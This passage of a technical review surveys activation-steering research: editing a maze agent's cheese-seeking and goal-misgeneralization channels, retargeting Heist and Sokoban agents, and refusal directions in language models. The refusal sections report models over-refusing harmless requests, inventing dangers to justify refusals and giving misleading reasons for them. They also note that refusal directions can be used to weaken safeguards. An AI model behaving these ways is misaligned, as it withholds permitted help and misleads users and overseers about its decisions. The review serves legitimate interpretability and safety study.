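Only the two edits that made the misgeneralization worse worked. The two that could have corrected it failed, and Mini and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they tried other coefficients for each vector. Turner listed the failures among the things he could not explain.

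A ceiling effect could explain part of the first failure. In half of the 100 mazes, the mouse already chose the cheese with a probability of 0.81 or more, so adding the vector could raise that probability only a little. But there was plenty of room for improvement in the mazes where the mouse preferred the corner, which are the ones where a correction matters most.

The vectors fall well short of repair as defined earlier. They fail the test of arrival because no edit made the mouse more likely to reach the cheese, so there was no correction whose transfer or preservation could be measured. The results also show why a claim that a vector "controls" a goal should specify the direction of control, because a researcher who had tested only subtraction could reasonably have expected addition to work too.

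Turner also tried the cheese vector on the sister network whose cheese lay in the top-right 6 × 6 squares during training. In maze 0, however, adding the vector did make that mouse seek cheese more. This is one maze and one network, but it suggests that the asymmetry does not hold for every such network.

### Does the mouse stop seeing the cheese?

Grietzer proposed that the cheese vector might encode whether there is cheese at a particular spot on the screen, rather than how much the mouse is attracted to cheese in general. Subtracting the vector would then keep information about the cheese from reaching the later layers. Adding it would strengthen the signal that cheese was there, which might change nothing if the network had already detected the cheese.

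If the vector encodes cheese at a particular position, as this hypothesis holds, it should work in any maze with cheese at that position, whatever the walls look like, and fail in mazes with cheese elsewhere. As predicted, the vector from maze 0 had no effect in maze 3, where the cheese was in a different place. It made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same position. In general, a vector transferred only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that encoded the mouse's attraction to cheese should not have depended so much on the cheese's location.

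A second prediction is that subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese. The team compared the mouse's choices at every square under the two conditions, and the choices were the same in mazes 0 and 12.

In maze 7 and a few others, the mouse behaved differently with the vector subtracted than it did when the maze had no cheese. Some difference is unsurprising, because the activations that the vector has to cancel change as the mouse moves. But the mismatch could also mean that the vector encodes something besides the presence of cheese. Mini and colleagues call hiding the cheese "an important approximation" to what the vector does and accept that it isn't a complete explanation. The network trained on the 6 × 6 region doesn't fit this explanation well either, since a stronger signal should make no difference to a mouse that has already detected the cheese.

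Even so, the hypothesis explains more than any rival, and it extends to the top-right vector, which encodes the difference an open corridor makes. In a maze without that corridor, adding the vector supplies the missing signal, but there is no signal for subtraction to remove. On this reading, all four edits follow the same rule, which is that an edit works if it changes what the network represents about the maze and fails if the network already represents what the edit would convey. This conjecture could be tested by subtracting a top-right vector in mazes where the corridor to the extreme corner is already open, which should weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner.

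If the rule is right, neither vector corrects what was wrong with the mouse. The mouse already registered distant cheese and went to the corner anyway, so stronger evidence of cheese does not fix the problem.

A commenter on the blog post suggested a way to find where in the network this kind of edit stops working. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture would trivially remove it, and subtraction should also work in later layers while the network is still decoding the picture. The first layer where subtraction fails would be roughly where the network begins to plan its moves.

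The method, as opposed to any particular vector, carried over well between networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the mouse, for regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15. Before testing the 14 he hadn't yet studied, Turner gave an 80% chance that subtracting a cheese vector would clearly work on at least 7 of them. It worked on nearly all of them, though the result for the 2 × 2 version was ambiguous because that version so rarely approached cheese. The 1 × 1 version, which is the most like the CoinRun agent, never went out of its way for cheese, so subtraction had nothing to remove.

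### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector changes 32,768 activations at once, so its effect gives little indication of which ones matter. Grietzer looked through the channels it affected and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse sought cheese slightly but reliably less, and nothing else in its behavior seemed to change. When the cheese was moved, the positive values moved with it. The team found eleven such channels, out of 128, by eye.

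A channel can correlate with the position of the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so the team tested the eleven channels by resampling. They ran the network on one maze and replaced the activations in these channels with the values from a different maze. If the channels affect behavior only by carrying the position of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should often change the mouse's choice.

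Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that later layers use it. The channels also carry other information, since resampling from a maze with the cheese in the same place would otherwise have changed no moves.

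A second measurement was less impressive. Over 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But those channels also changed behavior more than the others when the cheese was in the same place, when they should have had no effect. Turner thought the results were weaker than the hypothesis predicted. The team may have picked channels that strongly affect behavior in general, and averaging over all squares also dilutes the effect at the few forks where the cheese's position changes which way the agent goes.

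When the substituted values came from a maze with its cheese far from the top-right corner, the mouse did not go to that cheese's position. In most cases where the position was the bottom right, it headed for the top right, as it often does when real cheese is far away. When the substituted position was near the corner, the mouse went there. So the edit changed where the network represented the cheese, but it did not change whatever makes the misgeneralizing mouse less drawn to distant cheese.

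### Moving the target with one activation

If channel 55 represents where the cheese is, changing it should change where the mouse goes. The team clamped the activation at the grid position matching a chosen spot in the maze to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The natural value at the cheese is around 0.6, but a larger value worked better. The mouse often went to the chosen spot and ignored the real cheese.

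To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues scored each square of a maze by how readily the edited mouse would take the direct route to it. If the route has t steps and the mouse takes the correct one with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, then

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so long and short routes can be compared. On 13 × 13 mazes, averaged over all the squares the mouse could reach, editing channel 55 alone gave a score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

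These scores aren't success rates, so a score of 0.647 doesn't mean that the mouse reaches two targets in three. A route of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.52, but the mouse would follow it without a wrong move only about 7% of the time. On a route of 20 steps with a probability of 0.647 at each, it would manage this about once in 6,000 attempts. The mouse can turn back after a wrong move, so it will reach the target more often than that.

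The edit reliably steered the mouse to targets near the route from the starting square to the top-right corner, but became less reliable the farther the target was from that route. Turner guessed off the cuff that in the largest mazes, retargeting would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Scores were also lower on average in larger mazes, but the edit raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network.

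Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

This maze experiment comes closest to passing the use test. The mouse followed corridors around walls to reach a position that the researchers had written into the network, so the later layers must have used the edited value as a place to go. The cheese vector experiments never showed this. One of the researchers, in a dispute over whether channel 55 holds a belief about the cheese or part of a motivation to seek it, added that the channels are not interchangeable. Channel 88 had much the same effect as channel 55, but channel 42's effect seemed to be limited to certain parts of the maze. He described each channel as a gate that triggers its own cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions.

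Using this edit to correct the mouse would still be awkward. Somebody would have to know where the cheese was in every maze and write its position into the network, so that person would be doing the part of the task that the mouse gets wrong. The target is also hardest to move in the region where the mouse most needs correcting. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes before measuring the scores, so the scores can't show whether the edit would make the mouse go to real cheese that it normally ignores. Turner wrote that he did not think retargeting a highly capable system from the inside was a practical way to control it, and that he cared more about learning how motivations form in training.

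### Zeroing channel 121

An experiment published in July 2023 did make the mouse find the cheese more often. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes work on the same network at a much later layer, the last convolutional one. After that layer, the network only turns activations into a choice of move.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* begins with two mazes that differ by a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse must go up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 summed to 36.7 when the path led up and 1.9 when it led right.

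The author then collected mazes in which the mouse stood at a decision square and the channel's total was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, it lay upward in 99.5% of these mazes, and the mouse went up in nearly all of them. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95%, but the cheese lay in that direction in only 39%. In the rest, going up led to the corner. So a high value in channel 121 makes the mouse go up, which led to the cheese in training but often leads to the corner in new mazes.

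To test whether the channel causes the movement, the author set it to zero throughout 1,000 new mazes and compared complete runs with and without the edit. The cheese lay exactly in the bottom-right corner each time. The mazes were 15 × 15, because in the largest ones the mouse almost never found cheese in that position. Converted from the published percentages, the results were:

| | Original mouse found the cheese | Original mouse did not |
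|---|---|---|
| Edited mouse found the cheese | 366 | 157 |
| Edited mouse did not | 35 | 422 |

The edit raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40.1% to 52.3%. The edited mouse succeeded in 157 mazes where the original had failed and failed in 35 where the original had succeeded, a net gain of 122. Those are about 27% of the original mouse's failures and about 9% of its successes. In 422 mazes, neither version found the cheese. The published percentages add up to 98.0, so about 20 mazes are missing from the table.

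This improves performance on the intended goal, which neither the cheese vector nor the top-right vector did in this network. But much of the improvement comes from the choice of mazes. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so when the cheese is at the bottom right, it seldom needs to go up except to get around a wall. Suppressing "go up" will therefore help it reach the cheese in such mazes, whatever goal it is pursuing. The author chose this position to test whether the channel causes upward movement, and claims only that it does and that its signal is usually harmful in this set of mazes.

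With the cheese at the top left, the same edit would suppress the move the mouse needs. It would probably also do harm in the training region, where a high value in channel 121 almost always points to the cheese. The author did not run the edit on either kind of maze, so these results don't give a preservation rate, and the 35 broken mazes come from the conditions most favorable to the edit. The author also did not zero other channels in the same mazes for comparison, so the results don't show whether the effect is specific to channel 121.

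Channel 73 is the mirror image of channel 121 and steers the mouse right. With the cheese outside the training region and the mouse at a decision square, a high value in channel 73 sent the mouse right in 98% of mazes, though the cheese lay that way in only 33%. Zeroing this channel should therefore help when the cheese is at the top left and hurt when it is at the bottom right. This limits the method, because an engineer would have to know where the cheese was before deciding which channel to switch off.

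Zeroing 16 important channels at once in one of the original pair of mazes changed the mouse's choices a great deal, but the mouse still went to the cheese. No small set of channels at this layer therefore seems to fully determine the decision.

The agent may already have chosen between cheese and corner by this stage of the network. The author thinks that many components each push for a move, some along the route to the cheese and others along the route to the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. This doesn't explain why a component like channel 121 responds to the route to the corner. The author's "wild guess" is that the mouse first learned to run to the corner, then began to learn to seek cheese, and that training stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before it had lost the older habit.

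## Agents that switch between goals or follow plans

The maze team could move the mouse's target because some of the network's channels tracked the cheese. A network that pursues several targets in turn may have no separate channel for each. Heist, another maze game, is a test case. The agent has to reach a gem, and on the way it collects up to three keys to open locks, always in the order blue, green, red. A researcher trained a network with five convolutional layers until it had mastered the game, then studied how it tracked its current target.

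### Shared channels and spatial gating

The researcher ran the agent through a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end of the arm at every step, recording activations for a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem in a single run. The same channels responded to all four objects. A channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same pattern for each object, with correlations averaging 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one, but its overall level differed between objects. The network represented its target by the level of activation in these shared channels, so there was no separate gem channel to amplify.

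The levels come from a mechanism the researcher calls spatial gating. In the later layer, activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent picks up a key, the values around that spot jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 as the agent collected everything. The average therefore roughly tracks the agent's progress.

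### Shifting a whole layer

If the average level marks the stage of the game, adding the same number c to every activation in a layer should change the target:

h′ = h + c(1, 1, …, 1)

This steering vector's entries are all equal, and making it requires no contrasting examples. The researcher tried it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of the four arms, so the agent could go straight to any object.

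| Layer | Offset c | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| Late | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Late | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| Early | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| Early | +0.40 | Gem in 12.2% |

The agent still navigated competently, although it more often collected nothing at the extreme offsets. Using a contrast vector to steer the agent toward or away from an object, as the maze team had done, was far less effective.

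Spatial gating explains the result at +4.8. The shift makes the activations resemble those of a level where the blue key is already gone and the green key comes next. On this reading, the edit moves the agent along its fixed sequence without changing the sequence. Gating doesn't explain why −5.8 leads to the red key, and the researcher only guesses at some kind of wraparound. The figures are also peaks from a sweep over many offsets, and it is hard to predict which object a given offset will lead to.

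The gem results matter most for correcting a misgeneralized goal. Keys are useless in a maze without locks, so an agent that wanted only the gem would ignore them. The unedited agent's preference for the blue key closely resembles a misgeneralized goal, though it doesn't meet Langosco and colleagues' definition if the agent still reaches the gem afterward and earns its reward. Steering toward the gem worked in only 3% of runs when applied at the late layer, 12% at the early layer, and 50% at the very first layer. The researcher suggests that an edit at the first layer acts before the network has combined information about the targets and so bypasses the learned order. The first layer also contains channels that detect particular objects, including five that identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy. Shifting them all may stop the network from recognizing keys, in which case the edit changed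 what the agent perceives.

### Edits inside and outside the normal range

Clamping gives cleaner evidence about gating. When the researcher set the activations over three of the four arms to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. After the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the clamped arms, whatever they contained. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Gating therefore gives later layers information about where to go but little about what is there, so anyone using it to send the agent to the gem would first need to know where the gem is.

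The researcher also clamped one channel at one location. Some of these edits drew the agent to a different object, and different ranges of values in the same channel drew it to different objects. But most successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the network's normal activations.

An edit to a single channel may have to be large because a normal change of target shifts many channels at once. If a later unit adds up 32 channels with equal weights, and a normal change of target shifts each channel by 1, an edit to one channel has to shift it by 32 to have the same effect. The maze team's single-activation edit was also several times the natural value.

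Values this extreme weaken the claim that an edit changed a goal. The network almost never produces them in normal play, so they can't be how it ordinarily selects a target. The edits show only that the weights respond to an extreme input by turning the agent, which training had little chance to shape. The researcher reads them this way too, and adds that the uniform offsets may work through a different pathway from normal target selection. The zero clamp is better evidence because zero lies within the normal range. (Steering edits in language models can also be far larger than natural changes.)

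### When there is nothing to contrast

Contrast vectors can also fail to produce the intended behavior. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal. To favor the upper route, they added the difference in mean activations between successful runs along each route. The agent took the upper route 43% of the time without the vector and 41% with it.

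At the square where the routes split, the network receives the same input whichever way the agent then goes, so its activations h are the same and the contrast is h − h = 0. Any difference between the averages comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing. That difference reflects the consequences of the choice, and there is no particular reason to expect it to influence the choice itself.

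Poupart and colleagues instead calculated how a small change in h would affect the probability of the action taken:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, G is the score that followed, b is a baseline score, and ∇ₕ gives the direction in which changing h most increases the logarithm of that probability. Actions that led to scores above the baseline shift v in the direction that makes them more likely, and actions that led to scores below it shift v in the opposite direction. With this vector, the agent took the upper route 82% of the time, compared with 86% after retraining the weights.

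This solves the problem of the missing contrast, but makes it harder to interpret the result as a change of goal. The method builds the vector to make certain actions more likely, so a vector that only made the agent more likely to choose "up" at the fork would count as a success.

### Reading a plan from the network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The Sokoban agents that researchers have studied most closely use a recurrent network, which, unlike the mouse's network, carries activations from one step to the next. The network has three layers, which run three times before every move. Each layer holds a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 channels per square.

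Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the 32 activations at a single square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. Applied to every square, the probes produce a map of arrows that mostly join into paths from boxes to targets. Probes given only the board itself did much worse, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the route. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

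To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
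|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did better, but the random ones varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation of the random vectors' success rate across five sets was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in well over half the levels. The agent was evidently easy to disrupt in the desired way in some of these handmade levels.

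A harder test came from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, who edited a similar agent on difficult standard levels. They changed the activations only as far as necessary to raise a probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) p/|p|²

where p is the probe's vector. If the output is already above α, nothing changes. Edits to the direction of a box's next move worked 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, so the researchers also calculated a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious trap. That figure was 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction managed only 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case.

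In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they didn't need probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold the plan directly. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Removing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels changed it in 53.2%. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included cases when it was.

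### A new route to the same target

A plan is a sequence of future actions, and the goal is what those actions are meant to achieve. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, an edit counted as successful only if the agent still put every box on a target. So in every successful case, the agent pursued its original goal by a worse route.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it, which fits this account. They explain this by saying that they had edited only one square, leaving contradictory information on the others. That may be right, but the follow-up suggests why a partial edit would not last. Weights that respond to the board start a path next to each box and each target, and other weights extend these paths one square at a time until they meet. As long as the targets remain visible, the network keeps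 rebuilding plans that lead to them.

Edits also succeed less often as they move away from the choice of action and closer to the goal. In the follow-up, editing the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time. In the 2024 study, edits meant to change which target the agent would fill next worked 4.6% of the time on average and 13.2% at best. Those edits may have failed because the probe predicted the next target poorly, scoring 54.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for the box directions. Whatever the reason, the high success rates for routes don't show that the agent's goal is easy to edit.

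Some of the agent's preferences may not exist as activations. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training and favors short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of route length in the plan channels. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet first as the network extends them. A researcher who wanted to weaken this preference would have no route-length value to adjust, and would have to interfere with how the weights extend paths.

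The same paper argues that the plan channels act partly as a learned value function, which scores possible moves, and that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a learned goal through its own internal reasoning. If so, editing the channels might change the agent's values as well as its route. The existing edits don't distinguish between these effects, but blocking the new route after an edit could. An agent with only a changed plan should look for another way to its old target, while an agent with a changed goal should look for another way to the new one.

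### The missing experiment

Researchers have found no goal to edit in the activations of some agents. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes preliminary work on a five-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game of gathering, crafting and fighting. Probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted its next achievement and next item, but probes given only the raw observation did about as well. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals, though transplanting a small fraction of the weights from retrained copies did. The author suspects that the agent relies on reflexes tied to particular tasks. A different probe might still find a goal representation that these missed.

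No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have steered a reinforcement-learning agent from a demonstrated proxy goal back to the intended one. Poupart and colleagues made their agent prefer one of two acceptable routes. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) adds control over speed, formation and stealth to an already trained robot controller. Because the controller's activations did not directly represent avoiding cameras, the researchers had to use related measures, such as sideways motion, to choose which components to edit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses a mouse that ignores its cheese, but it does so by changing the mouse's training. The closest result to steering an agent back to its intended goal is the Heist agent's trips to the gem, which depended on an offset found by trial and error in one unusual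 maze.

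## Refusal directions in language models

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, and to answer the rest. Trained models still sometimes answer harmful requests, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, some models refuse questions like "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program but shares the word "kill" with violent requests.

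Nobody has shown that a misgeneralized goal causes models either to comply with harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones. Refusal is still a useful test case for steering because these two faults need opposite corrections. An edit that makes a model refuse more often will block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, unless its effect depends on which kind of request the model receives.

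### Estimating a refusal direction

A refusal direction is usually the model's mean activation on harmful requests, which it should refuse, minus its mean activation on harmless ones, which it should answer. Researchers record these activations in the residual stream just before the model begins its reply. Adding a positive multiple of the direction makes the model more likely to refuse.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues established the method in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction that was enough to control refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. People can also use the direction to weaken refusal, and steering vectors made for unrelated purposes sometimes weaken it by accident. Arditi and colleagues ignored the last layers when looking for the direction, because a direction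 found there might reflect only the words the model was about to produce.

Their harmful requests came from one dataset and their harmless ones from another, so the two sets differed in wording and topic as well as in harm. A difference in means captures all of these differences. To remove the extra ones, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used pairs of requests that share a template, such as requests for tutorials on picking a front-door lock and on planning a week's meals. In the model Qwen3-4B, directions made from 64 such pairs changed behavior more than directions of the same length made from unmatched datasets, so part of a conventional refusal direction is probably unrelated to refusing.

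Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before it answers. Written reasoning may partly resist steering, but Itai and colleagues found nearly the same trends with reasoning on and off, with average correlations of 0.94 for correct refusals and 0.93 for mistaken ones. (A correlation compares the pattern of an effect and not its size, so some resistance remains possible.)

### Eleven directions and one trade-off

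Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. They made a direction for each category by contrasting 32 prompts of that kind with 32 harmless ones.

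In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the refusal directions for two different categories of request was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The safety categories clustered together, separately from the incomplete and impossible requests.

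Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction on 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse. Each cell below gives the steered model's refusal rate on the prompts it should refuse, followed by its refusal rate on the harmless prompts.

| Direction made from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
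| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Raising the strength of the general safety direction from 10 to 60 produced 5 more correct refusals and 74 more mistaken ones. The other directions showed much the same trade-off, but at different strengths. For example, the advice direction at strength 10 did about as well as the incomplete-request direction at strength 30. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B showed a similar pattern at high strengths, where most directions made them refuse nearly everything. A model that refuses all 200 prompts is right on half of them.

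The comparison between the weakest steering and no steering is less certain. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse exactly half of each group. If Gemma did, steering at strength 10 reduced over-refusal and increased correct refusal, and the trade-off begins only above that strength. But in their results, Llama refused 44% of one group and 26% of the other at zero strength, so the 50% baseline may not be accurate for Gemma either.

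How can directions that differ this much have such similar effects? Part of the answer is that they still overlap a great deal. If r₁ and r₂ are directions of length 1, adding αr₁ also moves the activation along r₂ by

α(r₁·r₂) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.5, a push of 100 along one direction is also a push of 50 along the other. Two random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.02. Ten of the eleven directions also came from subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts, so they share a push away from ordinary requests. That can't be the whole explanation, since the eleventh, which had its own harmless prompts, behaved the same way.

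Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into features, to look for the overlap. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Of the 16,384 features at a layer, between 878 and 893 appeared in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. Steering with the average direction of a category's top ten features reproduced the trade-off, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

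The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in all 25 sampled refusals. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied, "I am not capable of stealing money from an old lady." A count of correct refusals would include that answer, although the model declined mostly for the wrong reason.

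### Invented dangers

Steering a model to refuse a harmless question can also make it generate a false reason for refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found the 250 features in Gemma-2-9B that best distinguished ten harmful requests from ten factual questions. When they clamped each feature to its average value on harmful requests, the model refused eight of 50 ordinary questions. It refused to explain how to learn Spanish, for example, on the grounds that learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

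Amplifying random features by a matching amount produced no refusals in 150 trials, so the edit passes the specificity test. The refusal rate is imprecise, because 8 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 29%.

The experiment does not show whether the edit made the model treat Spanish as dangerous or made it start a refusal and finish in the usual wording. The clamped features are consistent with both explanations, since three of the top 15 directly concerned harm, such as illegal drug deals, and four concerned general properties of discourse.

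In a further experiment, Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of a model's refusals without changing its decision to refuse. They added the difference between its mean activations on harmful and ordinary prompts while it answered ten questions that it already tended to decline, all about its own instructions. Safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the word list includes. Asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it couldn't give out information that might harm others. The reasons it stated would mislead anyone trying to find out why it had refused.

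### What stronger refusal costs elsewhere

The trade-off extends beyond refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) searched for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small model that had already had extensive safety training. They tested the features that were active while the model refused a single dangerous request and chose the one that increased refusal the most. They clamped its activation to 10 or 12 on every prompt.

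| Measure | No steering | Safety instruction | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Mathematics problems correct (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

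The safety instruction was a line of text telling the model to consider safety before responding. It was much less effective than steering at preventing harmful answers to single prompts, but it barely affected accuracy. It worked slightly better than steering against attempts to coax a harmful answer out of the model over several turns. Those attempts succeeded 55.9% of the time with no intervention, 32.6% with the feature clamped at 12, and 29.4% with the instruction.

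Over-refusal matters more than the rates alone show because most requests are harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the WildGuard rates at a clamp value of 10 would give about 32 more correct refusals and about 3,400 more mistaken ones. This overstates the problem for everyday use because WildGuard includes harmless prompts written to look suspicious. But even at a much lower rate, the added mistaken refusals would outnumber the added correct ones.

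The losses on exams and mathematics are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question, so it was getting the answers wrong. On the multiple-choice exam, it chose option C far more often than any other. They suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general capabilities. Their follow-up weakens that explanation, because amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also reduced accuracy, sometimes by more. With that feature amplified, the model incorrectly named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from clamping a feature to a high value on every token, whatever the feature encodes.

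A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B had a similar but milder result. Steering raised refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. It lowered the exam score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

The obvious remedy is to leave harmless requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors to do this. The behavior vector v pushes the model to refuse, and the condition vector c determines whether to apply that push:

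h′ = h + f·αv

Here f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues base the decision on the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. Since the projection lies along c, this similarity is

|h·c| / (|h||c|)

which measures how closely the activation lines up with c, ignoring sign. (In practice they also pass the projection through a squashing function.) An automated search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether f becomes 1 above the threshold or below it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the check takes place at layer 7, and steering switches on when the value is below 0.048.

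Lee and colleagues made the condition vector by comparing 4,050 harmful prompts with harmless ones. For the behavior vector, they attached the openings of refusals and of compliant answers to 100 harmless instructions, so that only the reply differed. They used the main axis of variation in each set of activations instead of a difference in means.

They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

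| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

With conditional steering, Hermes 2 Pro correctly refused about 288 more prompts and mistakenly refused 7 more. When Lee and colleagues added the behavior vector without the condition, refusals rose on harmful and harmless prompts alike. The condition also limits the loss of capabilities, because steering applies only to prompts that trigger it.

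This is the best result for refusal steering, but the test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless examples for the condition vector, and a typical one is a request to name two countries that use the euro. The test did not include borderline requests like the one about the Python process, which are the most likely to trigger the condition by mistake. The method also only added refusals in this experiment, so it could not correct a model's existing refusals of harmless requests.

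As in Li and Li's audit of tool choices, much of the system's success comes from the part that decides when to steer. The behavior vector pushes toward refusal regardless of the request. The condition vector can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only because the model's activations already carry that information.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

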